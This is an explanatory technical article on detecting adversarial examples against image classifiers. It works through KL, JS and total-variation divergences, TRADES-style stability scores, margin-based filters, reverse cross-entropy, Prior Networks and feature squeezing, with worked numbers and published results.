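# Detecting adversarial inputs with divergence and consistency measures

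## Adversarial inputs, divergences and the job of a detector

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. In the usual illustration, a person sees no difference between an altered photograph and the original, but the classifier's label changes. The problem is older than modern neural networks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it back through work on spam filters in 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that an attacker can construct such inputs for neural networks by following the classifier's gradients.

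*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) divides defences without a mathematical guarantee into three groups. Robust training changes the classifier so that small alterations to an input no longer change its prediction. Purification tries to remove the alteration from the input. Detection leaves the input as it is and refuses to classify it if it looks manipulated. Robust training and detection can both use a measure of how much a classifier's prediction changes when its input changes. Some training methods penalise that change. A detector can compute a similar quantity on inputs that arrive after training and treat a large value as a warning.

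### A small classifier under attack

Suppose a classifier sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into cat, dog and fox. For each photograph, it computes three raw class scores, called logits. A photograph of a cat gets 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The powers are roughly 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The margin, which is the top logit minus the second-highest, is 1.26.

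The attacker works within a perturbation budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the distance between them is at most ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. The distance is usually measured with a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε; the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value up or down by up to 8 steps on its 0-to-255 scale. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter the input's true class.

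Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used linear models to explain why such a small change matters. In a linear classifier, the lead of cat over dog is a weighted sum of the picture's 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, the lead falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.02 (an invented figure), the lead falls by 8/255 × 0.02 × 3,072, or about 1.93. The cat's lead of 1.26 becomes a lead of 0.67 for dog. If the new logits are 1.11, 1.78 and 0, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the classifier wrongly labels the picture as a dog. Random noise of the same size reduces the lead far less, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

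Deep networks are not linear, and NIST lists another possible explanation for their vulnerability, which is that they rely on features that do not match human perception. The attack derived from the linear argument still works on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

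Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is still learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, S for the set of changes within budget, y for the true label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The inner problem is the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a training image and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the result back inside the budget. The outer problem is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. In an early version with a one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial images of handwritten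 digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or higher. The gains are smaller with harder images and stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. The method is also slow, and NIST notes that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data.

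### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

A prediction is a probability distribution over the classes, so comparing two predictions means comparing two distributions. Suppose the clean cat image gets the prediction p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a mildly altered copy gets q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the attacked copy gets r = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The prediction q is less confident than p but still gives cat the highest probability.

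The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average, weighted by p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

KL depends on the order of the distributions, and KL(q‖p) is about 0.092. KL also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the second distribution assigns zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under the first.

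The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). It is half of KL(p‖m) plus half of KL(q‖m), here (0.0227 + 0.0211)/2, or about 0.022. Unlike KL, it is the same in either order and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, here (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event (in this case, "cat").

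| Measure | p and q (label still cat) | p and r (label now dog) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, from p | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| KL, towards p | 0.092 | 0.405 |
| JS | 0.022 | 0.093 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All of these are f-divergences, which means each has the form Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL, and f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation. JS also has such an f, but its formula is longer. Every f-divergence is zero for identical distributions and never negative. Merging classes can never raise an f-divergence, which matters when a system reveals only part of its output. If dog and fox become a single class "not cat", KL(p‖q) drops from 0.085 to 0.082, while total variation stays at 0.2.

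The measures also constrain one another. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2). For p and q, this bound is 0.206, and the actual total variation is 0.2. In p, cat leads dog by 0.5, so any prediction that brings dog level with cat has a total variation from p of at least 0.25 and, by Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at least 0.125. An attack that changes the prediction from cat to dog must therefore produce a measurable divergence from p, but a detector can measure that divergence only if it has p for comparison.

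### What a detector has to do

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, describes a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". For the attacked cat, a robust classifier has to recover the label "cat", while a detector only has to withhold the label "dog", which looks easier. If a perturbed picture still gets the right label, neither accepting nor rejecting it counts as an error, but rejecting a clean picture does. Otherwise a system that rejected everything would be perfect, so Tramèr's overall measure, robust risk with detection, counts failures on clean inputs as well as attacks that get through.

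When a detector rejects an input, the system returns no label, and a person or another system has to handle the input. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages that passes its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, so the analysts' queue held 45 other cases for each adversarial one. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation, and a small ℓ∞ budget does not describe such changes well. Not every application can reject inputs freely. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system may be free to reject adversarial inputs but still have to classify images that are merely noisy.

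Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject any input that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in three of the four adversarial-clean pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

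A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most attacks at a low FPR. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps a classifier fixed and trains a second network, the verifier, alongside it. The suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen label. With thresholds set on clean data, the system rejected 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Against PGD attacks aimed at both networks at once, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its AUROC was 0.79, but its TPR was only 39% at an FPR of 5% and 22% at an FPR of 1%.

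### Three attackers

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. The weakest attacker ignores the detector and builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this a zero-knowledge adversary. A detector must at least stop this attacker, but doing so is no evidence that it can stop a stronger one. Carlini and colleagues even say that there is no justification for studying this threat model.

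A second attacker can only query the system. He submits inputs and sees what comes back, as any customer of an online service could. If the system returns probabilities or logits, he can estimate the gradients from many small changes. If it returns only labels, he can feel his way along the boundary between two classes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. He can also train a substitute model of his own, attack that, and hope that the result carries over, which it often does. When a detector is in place, its rejections are visible too, and they give him information about where the threshold lies. (The middle case in Carlini and Wagner is a little different: their limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but lacks its parameters.)

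The third attacker knows the classifier, the detector, their parameters and the threshold. He can therefore search for an input that gets both the wrong label and a low suspicion score. An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Assuming such an attacker follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as new random numbers drawn for each input, as long as it is easy to replace and queries do not reveal it. A defence that withstands the fully informed attacker also withstands the other two, but success against either of them does not show that it would withstand this one.

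### The missing clean input

Robust training can compare a perturbed image with its original, which a detector does not have. In TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues present in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the training loss includes a penalty on the difference between the classifier's predictions for a clean image and for its perturbed copy. The algorithm can compute this difference because it makes the copy from the clean image and has both. Once the classifier is in use, the defender receives a single image and does not know whether anyone has altered it.

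In the example above, the defender sees r = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) but never sees p, so cannot calculate the KL divergence between the two (0.373). The output r is not suspicious in itself, since an unaltered photograph of a slightly cat-like dog could produce the same three numbers. If the attacker kept to the budget, the original lies within ε of the received picture, but that still leaves about 10^3780 candidates, because each of the 3,072 colour values has 17 possible settings (up to 8 steps either way, or no change).

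A detector therefore needs a stand-in for the clean input. *KoALA* (2025) stores an average representation of each class, called a centroid, and measures the KL divergence between these centroids and the representation of the received image. The paper's condition for a successful attack includes the clean representation and the attacker's perturbation, neither of which the detector observes in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead compare the outputs of two networks on the same image. Other detectors alter the received image and check whether the prediction stays the same, or compare a batch of inputs with a sample known to be clean.

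The lower bound of 0.125 applied only to comparisons with p, so it doesn't hold for any of these stand-ins. A genuine picture of an unusual cat can be far from the average cat and set off a false alarm. If the attacker has pushed the picture well into the region that the classifier labels "dog", a slightly altered copy will probably be labeled "dog" too, and the two predictions will hardly diverge.

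## Turning a robustness-training penalty into a detection score

A detector can perturb the input it receives and measure how far the prediction moves, even without a clean copy for comparison. During training, TRADES searches around each image for the small change that moves the prediction most. A defender can run the same search on an image of unknown origin and use how far the prediction moves as a suspicion score.

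### What the training penalties measure

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on splitting errors under attack into two kinds. In the first, the classifier already gets the clean input wrong. In the second, it gets the clean input right, but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface on which the top two classes tie. The two rates add up to the error rate under attack, and lowering one can raise the other. In a toy problem from the paper, inputs lie on a line and the true label flips at the end of every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows every flip makes no clean errors, but an attacker can make it fail on every input. If the classifier instead labels every input "positive", it is wrong on half of them, and no attack can raise that error rate.

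TRADES therefore minimises a sum:

min over θ of E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x)‖f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the vector of class probabilities. The cross-entropy CE is the negative log of the probability the classifier gives the true label, so it rewards accuracy on clean inputs. The KL term is the largest divergence an attacker within budget can cause, and β sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues wrote this term with a general loss and called its weight 1/λ. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) point out in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* that the published code uses KL in the search for the worst δ. Cross-entropy would give the same δ, because the cross-entropy between two predictions is their KL divergence plus the entropy of f(x), which does not depend on δ.

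Raising the weight β trades clean accuracy for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a fairly small network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. At a β of 10,000, the network that Helland and VanHoudnos trained labelled every picture "ship". Its prediction never changes, even under attack, so its penalty is zero. A detection score computed from this network would also be zero for every input, clean or attacked. A stable prediction is informative only if the classifier has learned to distinguish the classes.

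Zhang and colleagues note that the KL term can be estimated on unlabelled images during training because it does not use a label. For the same reason, a detector can compute it on an image whose true class is unknown.

Several other regularisers penalise related quantities. Virtual adversarial training (Miyato et al., 2018), for example, also penalises the largest divergence that a small perturbation can cause. It is called "virtual" because it uses the classifier's own prediction in place of the label.

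Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, make two randomly altered versions of each training image, for example by cropping and flipping it. They attack each version separately and penalise the JS divergence between the two resulting predictions. Neither prediction is for the clean image, so the penalty is zero if both attacks produce the same wrong class with the same probabilities. The ordinary adversarial-training loss, which stays in the objective, has to prevent that. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 55.2% under a 100-step PGD attack. Adding the JS penalty raised these figures to 86.5% and 56.4%. Applying the penalty to unattacked versions instead, which encourages consistency only under harmless changes, raised clean accuracy to 88.0% but lowered accuracy under attack to 53.1%.

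Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, keep the form of TRADES but replace KL with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance. This is the length of the shortest path between two predictions, where the length of each small step depends on how easily one could tell the neighbouring distributions apart. With two classes it has a simple formula. If a perturbation changes the difference between the two logits from m to m′, the distance is

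2 |arctan(e^(m′/2)) − arctan(e^(m/2))|

and never exceeds π. Picot and colleagues report up to about 2% more robust accuracy than with the KL penalty.

### From penalty to score

Write z for the image that the detector receives, which may or may not be clean. The detection score corresponding to the TRADES penalty is

S(z) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of KL(f(z)‖f(z + δ))

The defender chooses the radius ρ, which need not equal the attacker's budget ε. The computation follows the inner loop of TRADES:

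1. Run z through the classifier and store the prediction f(z).
2. Add a little random noise to z to get a starting point z′. The divergence is at its minimum when z′ equals z, so its gradient there is zero, and without the noise the search would never leave z.
3. Compute the gradient of KL(f(z)‖f(z′)) with respect to the pixels of z′, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the divergence.
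4. Pull z′ back to within ρ of z, and clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times. The largest divergence found is the estimate of S(z), and the detector rejects z if it exceeds the threshold.

For training on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and ten steps of 0.007 within a radius of 0.031. With these settings, a detector computes ten gradients for each image, while plain classification needs only one pass through the network. The estimate can be too low, since a gradient search may miss the worst perturbation.

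If an attacker has already altered z, the stored prediction f(z) is wrong. S(z) measures how easily another small change would disturb that prediction, so the detector works only if wrong predictions are less stable than right ones.

### Why confident attacks escape

For small perturbations, a short derivation shows what S(z) depends on. Let pᵢ(z) be the probability of class i. Then

KL(f(z)‖f(z + δ)) = Σ pᵢ(z) [ln pᵢ(z) − ln pᵢ(z + δ)]

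Expand this in powers of δ. The constant term is zero, because with δ = 0 the two distributions are identical. The first-order term is −Σ pᵢ ∇ln pᵢ · δ. Since pᵢ ∇ln pᵢ equals ∇pᵢ, this is minus the change in the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is always 1, so the first-order term is zero as well. The second derivatives of the probabilities also add up to zero, which leaves

KL(f(z)‖f(z + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ pᵢ (∇ln pᵢ)(∇ln pᵢ)ᵀ

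The matrix F is the Fisher information with respect to the input. The product δᵀFδ is large when moving the input along δ quickly changes the log-probabilities of classes to which the classifier assigns high probability.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* that, with an ℓ2 radius, the maximum of this approximation is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of F. For a CIFAR-10 image, F is 3,072 by 3,072, but they obtain the eigenvalue from a 10 by 10 matrix, with one row and one column per class. They use the corresponding eigenvector to build attacks for training, but a detector could use the eigenvalue as a fast estimate of S(z). Helland and VanHoudnos identify the same eigenvalue as the quantity that virtual adversarial training penalises.

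Wei and colleagues also express F in terms of the logits. It is the covariance of their gradients when each class counts in proportion to its probability:

F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

Each row of J is the gradient of one logit. As softmax saturates, the top probability approaches 1 and the matrix in the middle shrinks toward zero. F shrinks too, unless the gradients grow fast enough to compensate. The logits may still be changing quickly while the probabilities hardly move.

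With two classes, the middle matrix reduces to the single number p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the decision boundary and about 0.0025 when p is 0.9975. Suppose the worst perturbation within the radius lowers the logit margin by 1. If the margin starts at 1, the probabilities go from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.5 each, and the KL divergence is 0.111. If the margin starts at 6, the top probability falls only from 0.9975 to 0.9933, and the divergence is 0.0018, about 63 times smaller.

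| Margin before | Top probability before | KL after a drop of 1 | ½δᵀFδ | Squared Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.012 | 0.0088 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000033 | 0.000023 | 0.000076 |

At high margins, the divergence shrinks by a factor of about *e* for each extra unit of margin. A perturbation would have to lower the margin from 6 to about 2 to produce the same divergence as one that lowers it from 1 to 0. The Fisher–Rao distance shrinks at nearly the same rate, so switching to it does not help.

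S(z) is therefore high for inputs near the decision boundary, including images from attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. An attack that keeps raising the loss after that point, as PGD usually does, can move the image far into the wrong class, where the score is low.

In the earlier cat example, the clean picture had a margin of 1.26 for cat, and the attacked copy had a margin of 0.67 for dog. If we ignore the fox class, a drop of 1 in the margin gives a divergence of 0.101 for the clean picture and 0.120 for the attacked one, so a threshold that catches the attack would also reject many ordinary pictures. If the attacker doubles the budget to 16/255, the linear classifier gives dog a lead of about 2.6. The divergence then falls to 0.043, below the clean picture's 0.101, so the attacked picture looks less suspicious than the clean one.

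One fix is to divide the logits by a constant before applying softmax, which delays saturation. With a constant of 6, the divergences for starting margins of 1 and 6 become 0.0035 and 0.0028. The confident input's divergence is no longer negligible compared with the other's, but the score now hardly depends on the margin. It instead measures how steeply the logits change around z, so it separates clean from attacked inputs only if their slopes differ.

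### Counting the steps of a second attack

S(z) measures how far the prediction moves under a perturbation of fixed size. The A²D detector from *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead attacks every image it receives and counts the iterations until the label changes. A low count suggests that the image is adversarial. The reasoning is that training tends to move clean images away from the decision boundary, while attackers who want an invisible change stop just after crossing it.

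Zhao and colleagues first tested this reasoning with CLEVER, which estimates the size of the smallest perturbation that would change an image's label. Averaged over 100 CIFAR-10 images, the estimate was 0.385 for clean images, 0.274 for images from FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and 0.033 for images from BIM, which repeats that step many times. It was 0.013 for JSMA, which alters as few pixels as it can, and 0.0005 for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest successful change. Computing CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per image on one graphics card, so A²D uses the iteration count as a faster substitute.

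One version of the detector needs only clean data. It records the counts for 1,000 clean images and rejects any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below their mean, which gives a false positive rate of 10% on those images. The other version also needs examples of attacks. It finds the 100 images with the closest counts to the input's and gives the input their majority label, clean or adversarial.

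With BIM as the probing attack, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.998 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, 0.955 against JSMA, 0.864 against BIM and 0.712 against FGSM. The CLEVER scores put the attacks in the same order, so A²D was better at detecting images that an attack had left closer to the boundary. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak FGSM result to the classifier's low test accuracy of 80.3%, which made its clean images easy to attack as well. With another CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC against FGSM rose to 0.899.

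AUROC again does not show the false-alarm rate at a given threshold. On that second classifier, a probing attack needed an average of 14 iterations for adversarial images and 65 for clean ones. With the threshold at 35, A²D detected 93.0% of the adversarial images but was guaranteed to accept only 74.0% of the clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks designed to produce high-confidence mistakes. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the average number of iterations from 1.4 to 24.5, but it also doubled the perturbation's ℓ2 size from 0.41 to 0.82. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest combining A²D with an adversarially trained classifier, on which a confident mistake requires a perturbation too large to go unnoticed. In their tests of this combination, the high-confidence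 attack succeeded at most 3% of the time.

### Vulnerable inputs and attacked inputs

If closeness to the boundary is what matters, a detector might estimate it from the logits and skip the search. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) studies when this is possible. It distinguishes the logit margin, which takes one pass through the network to compute, from the input margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The input margin is the quantity of interest, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

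They call a classifier margin-consistent if its input margin and logit margin rank all inputs in the same order, and they prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for a perfect test. If it holds, then for every budget ε some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs whose predicted label an attacker could change from the rest. If it fails, the two margins rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. For any budget between that pair's input margins, one input is vulnerable and the other is not, but no threshold on the logit margin classifies both correctly.

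Real classifiers satisfy the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 robustly trained networks and estimated the input margins of 10,000 test images with an attack that looks for the nearest point on the boundary. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the ordering of the images by input margin with their ordering by logit margin. This statistic is 1 if the orderings agree on every pair of images and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. At a budget of 8/255, the logit margin of these networks identified vulnerable images with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. A threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones.

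The two exceptions had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, and both came from training methods that enlarge the input margin directly. For them, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged more than 80% of the robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 examples to train a small extra network that predicts the input margin from the classifier's internal representation. This cut the share of robust images flagged to 51% and 33%. A robust classifier may not have informative logits, so a defender has to check the ordering for each network.

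These figures describe vulnerable inputs, not attacked ones, a distinction that Ngnawé and colleagues stress. A vulnerable image is a normal image that an attacker could turn into an adversarial example with a small change. One of their networks, the large TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues trained with β = 6, classifies 84.9% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack in 2019, and AutoAttack, a later and stronger collection of attacks, lowered this to 53.1%. About 32% of the clean images are therefore correctly classified but vulnerable. A filter for vulnerable inputs should reject most of these, but if it were used to detect attacks, each of those rejections would be a false alarm.

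The filter can also miss adversarial images, because an image far inside the wrong class is not vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues found that their adversarial images had logit margins well below the thresholds, but those images came from an attack designed to land on the boundary. They leave inputs crafted for other purposes to future work. The logit margin is better suited to choosing which inputs should get a more compute-intensive check.

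### Training the output to reveal an attack

Scores based on closeness to the boundary use the classifier as it is. A defender who controls training can instead try to make clean inputs produce a pattern that attacked inputs are unlikely to share. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2018) does this by reversing the labels. With three classes, the ordinary training target for a picture of a cat is (1, 0, 0). The target under reverse cross-entropy is (0, ½, ½), so the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the wrong classes. After training, the defender flips the sign of every logit, which gives the right class the highest probability. If the network produces the logits −3, 1 and 1 for a cat, the flipped logits are 3, −1 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

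The aim is to make the losing classes equally probable. Pang and colleagues prove that the gaps between the losing probabilities shrink with the square of the training error, whereas their bound for ordinary cross-entropy shrinks only in proportion to the error. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the model labels it a dog, cat may keep more probability than the other losing classes. One of their scores, non-ME, is the entropy of the losing probabilities after they are rescaled to sum to 1. It is highest when they are all equal, so a low value is suspicious. Another score, kernel density, measures how close the image's internal representation is to those of training images from the predicted class.

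| Attack on CIFAR-10 and training method | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, non-ME | AUROC, kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.502 | 0.953 |
| Carlini and Wagner, reverse cross-entropy | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| High-confidence version, ordinary training | 0.000 | 0.288 | 0.754 |
| High-confidence version, reverse cross-entropy | 0.002 | 0.536 | 0.918 |

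Reverse cross-entropy makes non-ME useful against the standard attack and improves kernel density against both attacks. It doesn't reduce clean accuracy (the test error of one network was 7.13% with ordinary training and 7.02% with reverse cross-entropy). Against FGSM, however, the AUROC of kernel density fell from 0.997 to 0.980.

The confidence column shows the effect of saturation. An AUROC of zero means that almost every adversarial image received a more confident prediction than every clean one. A defender could instead reject very confident predictions, but would then miss the standard attack, which low confidence detects almost perfectly. Kernel density works better because it uses the internal representation, where an image can be unusual even if the classifier's confidence is high. Pang and colleagues also built an attack that targets the classifier and the kernel-density detector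 together. On CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy raised the minimum distortion this attack needed from 1.26 to 3.89.

Softmax discards information that a detector could use, because adding the same number to every logit leaves its output unchanged. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) trains a kind of classifier for detection, called a Prior Network, that also uses the logits' absolute size. The network raises *e* to the power of each logit and treats the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible predictions. For the clean cat picture these parameters are about 7, 2 and 1. If every logit were 2.3 higher, they would be about 70, 20 and 10. Both sets give the average prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the second Dirichlet distribution concentrates much more tightly around it. The sum of the parameters, called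 the precision, can therefore distinguish a picture that is ambiguous between known classes (an even prediction with high precision) from one that is unlike anything familiar (low precision).

Training such a network requires a target distribution for each image and a direction for the KL divergence. Malinin and Gales set the target parameter to 101 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. When similar pictures are labelled cat half the time and dog half the time, the forward divergence, KL(target‖network), combines the two targets into a mixture with one peak at "certainly cat" and another at "certainly dog". A single Dirichlet distribution can only cover both peaks by spreading out, so its precision drops and an ambiguous picture looks unfamiliar. The reverse divergence, KL(network‖target), averages the parameters to 51, 51 and 1, which gives the combined target one sharp peak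 midway between cat and dog, as is appropriate for an ambiguous picture. On CIFAR-10, the classification error was 14.7% with the forward divergence and 7.5% with the reverse.

To detect attacks, Malinin and Gales generate adversarial images during training and give them a target that favours the correct class but has low precision. The network therefore learns both to resist the attack and to mark the image as unfamiliar. To evade detection, an attacker has to reach the wrong class and also match the absolute size of the logits that a clean image would produce, which is a much stronger constraint than a score based on confidence alone would impose.

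Malinin and Gales report that attacks that changed the label and evaded the detector took more computation than attacks on adversarially trained networks or on networks that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off units. An attacker with enough computation can still succeed. Like those of Pang and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, these results predate 2025 and come from researchers attacking their own defences.

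Whether a network gives an input low precision also depends on its training examples. In a related test without attacks, Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, using images from a dataset other than CIFAR-10 as examples of unfamiliar input. The network then separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 test images with an AUROC of only 0.578, although the two datasets have different classes. Precision could be just as uninformative for an attack unlike any used in training.

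## Measuring whether a prediction survives harmless changes

Most of the scores in the previous section come from searching for a harmful change to the input. A simpler detector applies a change that should not affect the prediction, such as a slight blur. It runs the received image and the altered copy through the same classifier, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. This method needs no gradients and does not modify the classifier.

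Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, say that the alteration must reverse the effect of the attacker's perturbation when the image is adversarial and leave the prediction nearly unchanged when the image is legitimate.

If the alteration meets both conditions, a confident attack no longer escapes detection. For example, the classifier may be almost certain that the attacked cat picture shows a dog, with the prediction (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). A search within a small radius barely changes this prediction, because softmax has saturated. But if blurring removes enough of the perturbation to restore the clean prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the KL divergence between the two predictions is 1.49. A clean picture whose prediction moves from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) under the same blur scores only 0.013. The classifier's confidence in the wrong class therefore makes the attack easier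 to detect, provided that the blur undoes the attack.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues observe that images carry more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial inputs. They call a transformation that removes some of this detail a squeezer, and they test three kinds.

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a smaller number of levels. Rounding to pure black or white works well on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. If an attacker changes a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the change has no effect because both values round to 0. Rounding is less reliable on colour photographs, which use the whole range of values. With 4 bits per colour, neighbouring levels are 17 steps apart on the 0-to-255 scale. Rounding then removes an upward shift of 8 steps for 9 out of every 17 starting values, but increases it to 17 steps for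 the other 8.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated extreme values. Non-local means averages similar patches from a larger area of the image, so noise tends to cancel while edges remain.

Xu and colleagues compare the predictions on the original and squeezed images by summing the absolute differences between the class probabilities. This is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score. That suits a defender who does not know which attack to expect, but it also means that a single squeezer can cause a false alarm if it damages a clean image too much.

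They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used to set it scored above it. On CIFAR-10, their best combination (5 bits per colour, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means) detected 84.5% of the successful adversarial images from eleven attacks. It caught at least 98% of the images from every version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 55% of those from BIM and 21% of those from FGSM. The median filter alone reached 83.6%, so the other two squeezers added less than one percentage point. Rounding to 5 bits caught 31% overall. It caught less than 10% of the images from attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, since a large change survives rounding.

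All eleven attacks ignored the detector.

### Other transformations and other divergences

Many other image transformations can replace the squeezer. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures the KL divergence from the prediction on the received image to the prediction on its transformed copy. Some of the transformations change pixel values by adding noise, smoothing, rounding, or discarding fine detail as JPEG compression does. Others move the pixels by shifting, flipping, rotating, shearing or rescaling the image. Moving the pixels leaves the perturbation in the image but presumably weakens it, because the attacker tuned it for one alignment with the network's filters.

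Liu and colleagues tested these transformations on Inception V3, an image classifier, with 600 adversarial images each from FGSM, BIM and Carlini and Wagner's attack. No single transformation was reliable against all three, so they trained a small network, AdvJudge, to classify images as clean or adversarial from nine transformation scores. It detected attacks better than any of the nine scores alone, but training it requires adversarial examples, whereas Xu and colleagues set their threshold using only clean images.

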